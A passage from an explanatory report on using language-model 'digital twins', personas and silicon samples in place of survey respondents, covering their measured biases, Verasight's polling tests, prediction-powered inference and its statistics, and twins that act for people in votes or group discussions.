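The twins resemble one another too much, a problem called insufficient individuation. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, almost all the twins gave high school as their father's highest level of education. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.25 away from the answer of the person it represented, but only 0.18 away from the answer the model gave without any information about that person.

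Stereotyping means that the twins rely on a person's demographic group more than on the rest of the record. The main evidence is that the twins' answers were closer to the demographic personas' answers (0.13 apart) than to the real people's. This is not conclusive, because both sets of answers come from the same model and would share its tendencies even if it didn't stereotype anyone. A study of hidden fees and surcharges gives more direct evidence. Liberals favoured regulating these charges more than conservatives did, and the liberals' twins exaggerated that support.

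Representation bias means that some people's twins are more accurate than others'. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than another. This is a problem for the company with the question about ending a pregnancy, since many of the people with the firmest views on abortion are probably among those whose twins are least reliable.

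Peng and colleagues list opinions that the model adds to people's answers, which they classify as ideological biases. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, less objection to hiring algorithms, and less concern that targeted advertising invaded their privacy. An AI company that uses twins to gauge public opinion of AI should expect results that are too favourable.

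The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, already appeared in the question about African countries. The twins had near-perfect knowledge of facts that people often got wrong, and they chose the statistically sound answer more often than people did. Famous experiments were an exception. People tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins reproduced this tendency strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. The most likely explanation is that the training data included published accounts of the classic version.

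### How much of the failure is the model's

A low correlation could also mean that the records don't contain enough information to predict these answers. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program, XGBoost, separately on each of 106 outcomes. Unlike the twins, XGBoost needs some people to answer the new question first. It learns how their answers relate to their records, then predicts everyone else's answers.

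Even when the program was trained on 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. So the twins sorted people roughly as well as a small survey combined with standard statistics would have, without anyone having to answer the new question. This makes their correlation of 0.2 a better result than it seems on its own.

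The comparison also suggests that a better language model wouldn't be enough. Five hundred answers about personality, reasoning and spending may contain little information about whether someone would share a particular article. But the comparison doesn't show how accurate predictions from those answers could be, because a different program or data from many more participants might have improved them.

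### How 85% and 0.2 can both be true

Much of the conflict between the encouraging results and the mega-study comes from the choice of measure. Toubia and colleagues' twins beat random guessing by about 12.5 percentage points, and the mega-study's twins beat it by about 12. The questions were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that the twins got much worse. The earlier paper divided the twins' accuracy by people's own consistency and got 88%. The later one compared the twins' accuracy with a model that knew nothing about the person and found a gap of 0.014.

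Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation than 0.2. But according to Peng and colleagues, Park's team calculated it across questions for each person, whereas the mega-study calculated it across people for each question. Suppose Maria rates honesty, flattery and insults at 7, 3 and 1 out of 7, and Fred rates them at 6, 4 and 2. A simulation that predicts 6, 3 and 1 for everyone has an almost perfect correlation across questions for both of them, because nearly everyone prefers honesty to insults. But its predictions don't show which of them likes flattery more, and its correlation across people is zero.

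The choice of measure may not explain everything. A two-hour interview might capture a person better than 500 multiple-choice answers do, but it might also cover the same topics as the test. If a participant has spent ten minutes talking about her church, her twin can easily predict her answer about religious attendance. Peng and colleagues point out that outsiders can't judge how much the interviews overlapped with the survey, because the data are not public. The General Social Survey is also well known, so its questions and typical answers may have been in the model's training data. A good test would be to ask the interviewed people entirely new questions, as the mega-study did with its own participants, and to run demographic personas alongside their twins.

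### Silicon samples against opinion polls

Pollsters mostly want to know what share of a population holds a view, so they can tolerate errors about individuals as long as those errors cancel out. Verasight, an American survey company, has tested how well silicon samples estimate these shares. It has a commercial interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people, but it published its question wordings, prompts and errors in some detail.

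*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared 2,000 American adults with 2,000 GPT-5.2 personas that had the same demographic traits, party and 2024 vote. Other researchers submitted the questions, which ranged from the state of democracy to whether respondents could beat a velociraptor in a fight. On 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the simulated share of people choosing an option differed from the real share by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

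The errors were smallest where political loyalty largely determines the answer. On a question about restricting Black Lives Matter protests, the average error was 2.5 points. It was about 30 points on people's own experiences of inadequate medical care, and 33 on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. Averaged by topic, the error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The model is given only a persona's age, state and vote, which are of little use for predicting how a doctor once treated that person.

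Morris and Leff excluded questions that allowed several answers from these averages because the personas matched real people so poorly on them. The personas never chose 24 of the 77 options, including four that more than 30% of real people chose.

The company then tried to build the best silicon sample it could, a system called THESEUS. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes the system, whose simulated respondents are personas, not digital twins, despite the paper's title. The researchers drew 1,000 anonymous records from a census survey. They used statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 real interviews, to predict each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of their finances and source of news. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated respondent was to choose each answer to 16 political questions.

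The average error fell to 6.6 points. THESEUS was off by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections, and by 2.1 on approval of President Trump. A new poll of 1,000 people would have been off by nearly as much from sampling error alone. But the error was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike in Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the model's training, and 11.0 on how Congress should trade off taxes against social spending.

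The prompt included a warning that many Americans have never thought about DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third parties or deportation policy, and that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer on these topics for people who pay little attention to politics. Four of the five largest errors were on these topics, so the warning either wasn't enough or made things worse. People who knew the test questions had adjusted the prompt to them by hand and still didn't get good answers.

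The results by party were worse than the national ones. Across the 16 questions, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. THESEUS made Republicans too liberal and Democrats too conservative, and these errors partly cancelled in the national figures. The language model may not be the only cause, because the researchers predicted each respondent's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which could produce more Republicans with liberal opinions than really exist. Increasing the number of respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average national error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

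### Whether newer models do better

The model matters less in these tests than one might expect.

| Test | Models | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accuracy between 67.9% and 71.9% for every combination of model and prompt |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur | No other model significantly better than GPT-4.1 |
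| Morris and Leff | GPT-5.2 | Not tested |
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, a GPT and Claude combination | Overall error about the same |

Peng and colleagues got their best results by setting GPT-4.1's randomness to zero, which raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.23. Further training on the participants' own records gave no significant improvement. Centaur, the model that Binz's team fine-tuned on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1. However, it had been trained to answer one question at a time, and here it had to complete whole surveys.

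Verasight's errors shrank over time. Its earliest test used GPT-4o-mini with simple personas and missed Trump's approval by about four points, twice as much as THESEUS. But the company had changed nearly everything else besides the model, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model caused the improvement. When the researchers varied one thing at a time, the largest gain came from telling the model to reason through each respondent's profile before answering, which cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Giving it current news made most answers worse, because the simulated respondents all moved towards the national picture in the news briefing.

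Hyper-rationality may be part of the reason. Developers train models to know more and reason better, which doesn't make it easier for them to imitate someone who has never heard of a policy. None of these tests used a model newer than GPT-5.4, so a later one might do better. But the results show that a company can't assume a new model will match real answers more closely just because it scores higher on mathematics or programming.

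### Good enough for what?

In one of the mega-study's experiments, on privacy in online advertising, the twins ranked advertising practices from least to most invasive in much the same order as people did. But they rated the practices less invasive overall, and there was almost no correlation between how strongly a person objected and how strongly that person's twin did. An advertiser could have used the twins to choose the least offensive practice, but not to predict whether customers would be upset or which ones would object most.

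Similarly, if the company with the chatbot wants one reply for everybody, it mainly needs the simulation to rank the replies correctly. To adapt the reply to each user's politics, it would need accurate figures within each political group, which THESEUS did not provide. To choose a reply for an individual user, it would need a correlation across people far higher than 0.2.

The evidence is discouraging for staff who want to know what they have overlooked. The twins varied too little on nearly every outcome, and Verasight's personas never chose some answers that more than 30% of people gave. Such a sample could miss a concern shared by a third of the public.

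Silicon samples matched real answers best on presidential approval and voting intentions. Pollsters already publish results on both regularly, so simulating them saves little money.

The staff can't count on their own judgement to spot the bad results either. Peng and colleagues gave 68 people (mostly academics, managers and students) the starting averages from five of the experiments and asked them to predict how real people and twins would each respond to a change, such as making a green energy plan the default. The real effect fell within the margin of error of the group's average prediction in all five experiments for people, but in only two of the five for twins.

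## Correcting many simulated answers with a small human sample

If the company knew that its personas overstated support for a reply by 8 percentage points, it could subtract those 8 points. Statistical calibration estimates this kind of error by putting the same question to a small sample of real people, then removes it from the large set of simulated answers. This still requires some human answers to every question, so calibration doesn't escape the validation regress. Its purpose is to get more information from each human answer.

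### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose the company wants to know what share of adults think the chatbot should ask about the user's circumstances first.

1. It asks 100 randomly chosen adults, and 52 say yes. The human mean is 0.52.
2. The model predicts the answers of those same 100 people from a few facts about each, such as age, region and party, without seeing what they said. Each prediction is a probability of saying yes, and the average is 0.60.
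3. The model makes the same kind of prediction for 10,000 other adults from the same population. The company has the same facts about them but no answers. These predictions average 0.63.
4. The company adjusts the human mean by some fraction λ of the difference between the two averages.

Hullman and colleagues give the formula for n people who answered and N who did not. Y is a person's answer, X the facts about someone who answered, X̃ the facts about someone who didn't, and f the model's prediction:

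estimate = (1/n) Σ Y − λ × [(1/n) Σ f(X) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃)]

With λ = 0.5, the company gets 0.52 − 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.63) = 0.535.

The estimate goes up because the model's predictions are 3 points more favourable for the 10,000 than for the 100. This suggests the random draw included slightly too many of the kinds of people who say no. The company raises its estimate by only half that difference because the predictions are only partly reliable.

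The model overstated support among the 100 people by 8 points, but this doesn't bias the estimate. If it had overstated everyone's support by another 20 points, the two averages would have been 0.80 and 0.83, and the estimate would still be 0.535. Because both groups come from the same population, the difference between their average predictions would be zero on average over many repetitions of the survey. The choice of λ therefore affects the estimate's precision but doesn't bias it. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model and gives 0.52, while setting it to 1 subtracts the full measured error of 0.08 from the simulated figure of 0.63 and gives 0.55.

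The company must not train the model on the 100 answers first, because the model would predict those people unusually well, and its error on them would understate its error on everyone else. Training it on older polls about the same question is harmless, since that affects both sets of predictions alike.

### Related corrections

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, starts with the model's average for the whole population and subtracts the error the researcher measured on the people who answered. Hullman and colleagues note that when estimating a mean from a simple random sample, this correction is the same as PPI with λ = 1. The method is more useful when the researcher surveys some groups more heavily. If the company asks one in 10 young adults and one in 100 older ones, each young person's error counts for 10 people and each older person's for 100. The researcher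 has to know these sampling probabilities, which is why the method is called design-based.

Plug-in bias correction, which Ludwig and colleagues describe, uses the human sample to estimate how the model's error depends on a person's characteristics. Suppose the model overstates support by 14 points among younger adults and by 2 among older ones, and the two groups are equal in size. The company would subtract 14 points from each younger person's prediction and 2 from each older person's, then average the results. The overall correction is again 8 points, but the figures for each age group are now right too. However, a company with 100 human answers and a dozen characteristics may mistake chance patterns in the errors for real ones and build them into its estimate. The PPI formula doesn't require an accurate description of the errors.

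Another version fits a straight line that predicts the human answers from the model's predictions, then uses it to convert the large set of predictions into expected answers. For a mean, this gives the same formula as PPI, with the slope of the line as λ. A λ of 0.5 means that when the model puts one person's chance of saying yes 10 points above another's, the real difference is 5 points on average.

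All these methods need predictions about real people, or at least about descriptions that follow the real population. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds fully invented cases, though it works with texts that people have annotated rather than with survey respondents. The model writes a new text based on each real one, which links the two, and the method gives the invented texts weight only to the extent that their errors help predict the errors in the real ones. In large samples, useless invented cases therefore do no harm. A company that added 1,000 invented respondents to its 100 real ones without such a method would not have this protection.

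### How much precision the simulated answers add

The gain depends on how well the model predicts which people will say yes. Let σ_Y be the standard deviation of people's answers, σ_f that of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between the two across people. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary if the company repeated the whole exercise:

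variance = σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_f² (1/n + 1/N) − 2λρσ_Yσ_f/n

Simulated answers are cheap, so suppose N is so large that 1/N is practically zero. Then

variance = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

This is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f. Putting that value into the formula gives

variance = σ_Y² (1 − ρ²) / n

A survey of m people without any simulation has a variance of σ_Y²/m. The two are equally precise when

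m = n / (1 − ρ²)

This m is the effective sample size. The table applies the formula to 100 human answers. Its figures were calculated, not measured in an experiment, assuming unlimited predictions, the best possible λ and a question on which opinion is evenly split.

| Correlation ρ | What 100 human answers are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.8 points |
| 0.2 | 104 | 9.6 points |
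| 0.35 | 114 | 9.2 points |
| 0.5 | 133 | 8.5 points |
| 0.7 | 196 | 7.0 points |
| 0.9 | 526 | 4.3 points |

At the mega-study's correlation of about 0.2, even a million simulated answers make a sample of 100 people at most about as precise as a sample of 104. At 0.7, they nearly double the effective sample size. The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a weak predictor adds very little, however many simulated answers researchers generate.

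The number of predictions matters more when the correlation is high. With ρ = 0.7 and predictions for only 100 people besides the 100 who answered, the estimate is as precise as one from 132 human answers alone. With predictions for 1,000 more people, it is as precise as one from 180. This limits what digital twins can contribute, because the company has long records for a limited number of people, whereas a census can supply the few facts needed to build thousands of personas.

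A badly chosen λ can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone. Suppose the model gives a yes or no for each person instead of a probability, so that its predictions vary as much as the real answers. The best λ at ρ = 0.2 is then 0.2. If the company uses λ = 1, its 100 human answers give only as much precision as about 63 would alone, because the correction adds more noise than it removes.

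The company may care more about the difference between two replies' ratings than about either rating alone. Chen and colleagues show that when the same people rate both replies, the usefulness of the predictions for this comparison depends on the correlation between the real and predicted differences. A model might correctly predict that religious people dislike both replies but fail to predict which one they dislike more. It would then predict each rating fairly well but add nothing to the comparison. A model can also predict the difference well but the individual ratings poorly.

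### The gains that researchers have reported

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies PPI to experiments. It treats human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as observations that may or may not be informative, and it provides a method for choosing the most economical mix of the two. In one application, reported by Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%.

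In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried PPI on ordinary survey questions. They had 100 human answers to each of three questions: what people had eaten in the previous 24 hours, whether they live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used four language models, all small or from 2024, to predict the answers, and compared several ways of prompting and fine-tuning them.

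Without correction, the simulated averages were off by an average of 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. Correction with a well-chosen λ reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. But 100 randomly chosen people would also give an unbiased estimate without any simulation, so the fair test is how much precision the simulated answers added.

The largest gain was 14%, on the diet question, using personas that a model had written from each person's earlier answers. The diet survey had asked people the same question on an earlier day, so the personas could draw on each person's previous answer to it. A company asking a new question wouldn't have that advantage. The same method gained 5.6% on living standards and 1.0% on the Supreme Court, for an average of 6.9% across the three questions. The other methods averaged between 1% and 4%.

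If the formula for a mean applies to both studies, the 13% and the 14% each correspond to a correlation of about 0.35. A 14% gain narrows the margin of error by only about 6%.

Krsteski and colleagues also found that trusting the model fully (λ = 1) made every method less precise, with average losses between 32% and 43%. The best values of λ were about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the model's answers got almost no weight on the last question.

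They then asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting it. A researcher can't use the same answers for both, for the reason given above. The error was smallest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using more for fine-tuning tended to improve precision but raised the error and made the results less predictable.

Hullman and colleagues offer three reasons why the gains have been modest. The first is that models are still inaccurate. Better ones may help, although newer models made little difference in the tests of twins and silicon samples. The second is that people are hard to predict, because many don't hold a consistent set of political views and their answers vary over time. Suppose people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.64 and the changes are random. Even perfect predictions of each person's stable opinion would then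 correlate with their answers at only 0.8, and 100 human answers combined with those predictions could be worth at most 278 human answers alone.

The third reason is that the correction methods may waste information. PPI normally uses one number for each person, but *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) proposes using the model's whole range of predicted answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, predictions may average 4 both for someone whose predicted answer is 4 and for someone whose predicted answers are split between 1 and 7. Researchers can use the human sample to test whether that difference helps to predict real answers. But no correction can extract information that the predictions don't contain. Chen and colleagues note that when both answers and predictions are yes or no, standard PPI with the best λ is already as efficient as any such method can be in large samples.

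### How much human data a model's predictions replace

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define a similar-sounding but different measure called equivalent sample size. It is the smallest number of people whose data an ordinary statistical algorithm would need to predict individuals as well as the model does. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of respondents to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey, and had it predict four facts about each. The survey data came out after the model's training had ended, which limits the risk that the answers were in its training data.

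| What GPT-4 predicted | Equivalent sample size, at least |
|---|---|
| Whether the person owns a home | 590 to 676 |
| Whether the person drinks | 41 to 59 |
| Hourly wage | 17 to 20 |
| Whether the person smokes | 1 |

These are lower bounds at 95% confidence, so the true numbers could be higher. The two ends of each range come from two different algorithms. For smoking, Gao and colleagues couldn't rule out that an algorithm trained on one person's data would do as well as GPT-4. GPT-4's predictions were wrong for 23% of people on smoking and 24% on home ownership, but smoking is probably easier to guess. Most people don't smoke, so an algorithm that predicts "non-smoker" for everyone is usually right.

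Gao and colleagues measure predictions about individuals, while effective sample size measures the precision of a corrected estimate for a population. An equivalent sample size of 600 therefore doesn't make the model as good as a poll of 600 people. A poll of that size would estimate the share of homeowners to within about 4 points. GPT-4 was wrong about 24% of individuals, and if all those mistakes went in the same direction, its estimate of the share would be off by 24 points.

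Such measures can differ widely, as they do for the mega-study's twins. Judged by correlation, the twins' equivalent sample size was about 180, meaning that XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match them. But adding such twins to a survey of 1,000 people would make it only as informative as a survey of about 1,042.

### Who has to answer

PPI assumes that the people who answer and the people whose answers the model predicts come from the same population. If the company recruits its 100 people from its enthusiastic users, the correction will make the simulated public resemble enthusiastic users. When the groups differ only in known ways, such as age, the company can reweight the sample to match the population.

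PPI can't do this when whether people respond depends on the answer they would have given. Suppose half of all adults favour the reply, but 60% of supporters and only 30% of opponents respond to the survey. Two thirds of the respondents will then be supporters. If supporters and opponents have the same mix of ages, regions and parties, the model's average prediction will be the same for respondents as for everyone else, so PPI will leave the survey's 67% support unadjusted. This could easily happen with a question about ending a pregnancy, which some people find too painful or offensive to answer.

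In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, industry researchers Tigre and Souto (2026) tested a related correction that also accounts for who replies. It requires a list of everyone invited and a record of who responded. In their simulations, the error stayed below 0.03 as long as either the model of who replies or the model of what people answer was right. When replying depended on the missing answers themselves, the error was about 0.23, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. They found the same contrast in real survey data after deliberately hiding some of the answers.

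Correcting the national figure doesn't correct the figures for each group. The model that overstates support by 14 points among younger adults and by 2 among older ones has an average error of 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from everyone leaves the younger group 6 points too high and the older group 6 points too low, which is worse than the older group's original error. Krsteski and colleagues saw this in the diet survey, where one overall correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The correction helped the other five groups they examined.

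A company that wants separate figures for each group therefore needs enough human answers from each. If 15 of its 100 respondents are under 30 and the correlation between simulated and human answers is 0.2, adding the simulated answers gives about the same precision as 16 human answers alone, and the margin of error for young people is still about 25 points. The correlation can also differ between groups, so a model that improves estimates for the whole population may not improve them for a minority.

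Each new question needs its own human answers too. The company can't infer much about its error on one reply from the 8-point error on another, as the earlier results on politics and health care suggest. Tigre and Souto treat any validation as specific to a family of questions, a version of the model, a prompt, a population and a time. A model update is the easiest of these changes to handle. The company can have the new version predict the answers of the same 100 people and the same 10,000 others, and reuse the human answers as long as opinions haven't changed.

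The correction also doesn't change the individual simulated answers. The company may have a good estimate of the share of adults who want the chatbot to ask about the user's circumstances (53.5%), but if it asks the personas why, their reasons are no more trustworthy than before.

### Why there is no minimum sample size

The number of human answers a researcher needs depends on how small a difference matters, how much risk of missing it is acceptable, how much people's answers vary and how well the model predicts them. Krsteski and colleagues got reasonable estimates with 100 human answers, but they chose that number for their experiment, and it is not a general threshold. With plenty of simulated answers, the formulas from Chen and colleagues reduce to multiplying the usual sample size by 1 − ρ².

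Suppose the company wants to test whether support differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference to detect | People needed without simulation | With ρ = 0.2 | With ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 188 | 100 |
| 5 points | 785 | 754 | 400 |

Halving the difference quadruples the required sample in every column. So 100 people could be enough for one purpose and far too few for another, even with the same model and question.

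The company won't know the correlation in advance, and a small trial gives only a rough idea of it. If it finds a correlation of 0.2 among 100 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, so the gain could be between nothing and 19%. The formulas also hold only approximately in small samples, where the same few answers are used to calculate both the estimate and λ. The correction is right on average over many samples, but the estimate from the company's one sample could still be wrong. Hullman and colleagues warn that researchers often overlook that no method can guarantee an error-free estimate from a particular sample.

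### Does the human sample already answer the question?

Hullman and colleagues object that once a researcher has enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably, those answers alone may be enough to answer the research question. In the worked example, the 100 people alone put support at 52%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The corrected figure is 53.5%, with a margin that is hardly smaller. The company could have learned without the model that opinion is roughly evenly divided.

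The strength of the objection depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person. If the model overstates everyone's rating by about the same amount, a handful of people are enough to measure the error, even on a question where ratings vary widely and a survey would need hundreds. If its errors vary as much as people's answers do, measuring the average error takes as many people as measuring average opinion directly. The correlations researchers have found so far between simulated and real survey answers are much closer to the second case.

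Hullman and colleagues reply that small gains can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and human data are expensive, as in research on health interventions. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 participants and each costs $2,000 to recruit and follow up. At a correlation of 0.35, the researchers could get the same precision with about 878 participants and save nearly $245,000. Studies of small effects, or with many experimental conditions, could also benefit, since they often need larger samples than researchers can afford.

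The company's decision about the chatbot also has high stakes, but survey answers are cheap to collect. With a correlation of 0.2, the correction would improve the precision of a survey of 1,000 people as much as asking 42 more people would. If an answer to an online survey costs $5, that would save the company about $200, which is less than it would pay someone to set up and check the correction.

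## Digital twins that are regularly updated by the people they represent

Statistical calibration needs new human answers to every question. A company that faces hundreds of decisions a year could instead keep in touch with the same volunteers and let their twins answer between sessions. If Maria were one of them, the procedure would run in a loop:

1. Maria answers questions about her views.
2. The company builds a twin from her answers.
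3. The twin answers new questions or votes on her behalf.
4. Maria reviews a random sample of its choices and marks the ones she would have made differently.
5. The company adds her corrections to the record and refits the twin.
6. If the twin makes more errors than an agreed limit allows, the company suspends it and asks Maria directly until a new version passes.

Unlike in calibration, Maria's corrections are used to update her own twin. Reviewing also takes less work than voting. If the twin casts 2,000 votes and she checks a random 60, she learns something about the other 1,940 with 3% of the work of casting every vote herself.

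### Which steps researchers have built

Many teams have built digital twins from people's views, and they don't always need a special interview to do so. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins built from a long-running German household survey that are roughly as accurate as twins built from purpose-made questionnaires. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) uses politicians' tweets and speeches to build models of them, then predicts their votes from the text the models generate.

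As Maria's record grows, the company has to decide how much of it to put in the prompt. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) points to mixed evidence. Summaries of Park's interviews predicted people's answers almost as well as the full transcripts, but a summary of Toubia's questionnaires did worse than the complete record. Relevance seems to matter more than length. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) predicted answers to personality tests nearly as well from the most relevant parts of a person's record as from all of it. Maria's sessions could therefore be short if the company knew which decisions were coming.

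Zhang and Ma also tried something close to refitting, using some real answers to correct the twins' personality scores. One correction per question nearly eliminated the difference between the human and simulated averages, but it hardly improved the correlation across people on individual questions. Maria's twin would therefore still be about as poor a guide to Maria after this correction as before.

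The review and the suspension seem to exist only as proposals. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI, argues that an agent acting for someone needs continuous checking. It also wants a rule for when the agent should decide alone and when it should consult the person, but doesn't say what the rule should be.

### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

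Two experiments come close to having a twin act for a person. The first is by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. Augmented democracy is the idea that each citizen could have a software agent that votes on individual policies, so nobody has to accept a party's whole programme.

The researchers used 8,719 choices that 267 people made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The website showed visitors two proposals at a time, from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and visitors chose the one they preferred. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, each with a short description of the person (age, sex, education, location and political orientation), and then had the models predict the other half's choices.

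The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B scored about 70%. The models usually did better than a rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They were also right in 65% to 77% of cases where both proposals came from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

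However, the models had never seen any choices by the people in the test half, so they would have voted the same way for every 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro. That makes these agents personas rather than digital twins. They were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education. Some of their choices depended on which proposal came first.

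The results for the whole group were more impressive. The researchers used R², which is 100% for a perfect linear match, to compare the proposals' popularity in a small sample with their popularity among all 267 participants. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of roughly 30%. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The gain was larger when the model also had some of a person's own choices to learn from, as it would if people regularly updated their twins. But the study estimated the preferences of the 267 volunteers, not of Brazilians as a whole, and Gudiño and colleagues don't consider the technology ready for use in a full system.

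### Standing in for people in a group discussion

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, had language models replace people in one step of a group discussion. They used records from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a common statement, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained a small model and a larger one to write the critiques when prompted with the question, the draft and the person's own opinion. They tested both models on people and questions left out of training.

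A representative doesn't have to use Maria's exact words. If Maria would write that a wealth tax must stay mild, and her representative writes that a severe tax would drive people abroad, the revised statement may come out the same. Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge representatives by what happens to the outcome:

gap = max L(E[Q(ω)] with the real people, E[Q(ω)] with their representatives)

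Here ω is the final statement, Q measures how much each participant gains from it, E is the average over repeated runs, and L measures the difference between the two averages. The maximum is over all the discussion procedures and measures of gain under consideration, so a good representative has a small difference even in the worst case.

The experiment estimated the gap for one procedure and one measure, a model's prediction of how much a participant would agree with a statement. When the fine-tuned models wrote the critiques, predicted agreement fell little or not at all, even when the models replaced everyone in the group. Models without fine-tuning did significantly worse. The experiment didn't test whether the models' critiques matched the real ones, so it has no accuracy figure comparable to the 76.7% in the Brazilian study.

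An automated judge also compared the revised statements with those based on real critiques. The weakest model scored 13% below the best possible when it replaced one person and 30% below when it replaced everyone. Jarrett and colleagues think the 13% gap is small because the drafting model tends to disregard outlying critiques. This is a problem for the test because if Maria is the outlier and the procedure would have ignored her anyway, a bad representative doesn't change the statement and still gets a good score.

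No participant judged whether a representative had spoken for them. Jarrett and colleagues call for such a check. They say they built the representatives for simulation and don't advocate using them to replace people's accountability for decisions.

### What makes a twin go out of date

The most obvious cause is that the person changes. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They built simulations from what people had said before 2023 and compared them with the same people's later answers. For the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, work and politics, GPT-5.4 gave these results:

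| What the model knew about the person | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to each set of questions | 53.1% |

Adding years of survey answers improved results by 2.4 percentage points over background facts alone. The simulations did best on stable topics, such as family, religion and political values, and worst on social integration, leisure and personality.

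These figures don't show how quickly a twin becomes outdated, because Jia and colleagues tested the twins only on answers given after the cutoff. They would have needed to compare the twins' accuracy on answers from before and after it. They also left people's earlier answers to the regular questionnaires out of the prompt. A company that regularly updates its twins would have those answers, and simply repeating what Maria said last year might be more accurate than any of these simulations.

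If the company tells the model the date and the recent news instead of asking Maria again, her reaction to that news may still be hard to guess. Zhang and Ma tested this approach with a survey repeated during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but their predictions hardly improved. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever it was told about the period.

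Even if Maria stays the same, her twin may be asked about a new issue. Her record could contain nothing about chatbots that remember past conversations, and she may have no opinion on them until somebody asks her. Verasight's silicon samples had this problem with the American strike in Venezuela. Maria's twin will still vote unless the company allows it to abstain.

The company may also replace the underlying model. Zhang and Ma built twins of the same people with several models, and the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 experimental effects, depending on the model. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 had almost the same overall accuracy, 72.0% and 71.9%, and both reproduced seven effects. But only 1.3% of the older version's twins refused the risky vaccine from Toubia's study, compared with 9.4% of the newer version's. A company that checked only overall accuracy would have missed this change.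 So after replacing a model, the company should rerun decisions that Maria has already reviewed and look at the ones that come out differently.

### What 60 correct decisions show

Suppose Maria reviews 60 votes, drawn at random from those her twin cast this year, and agrees with every one. If the twin's true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^60

If the error rate were 4.9%, a sample of 60 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. A single error in the sample would raise that limit to 7.7%.

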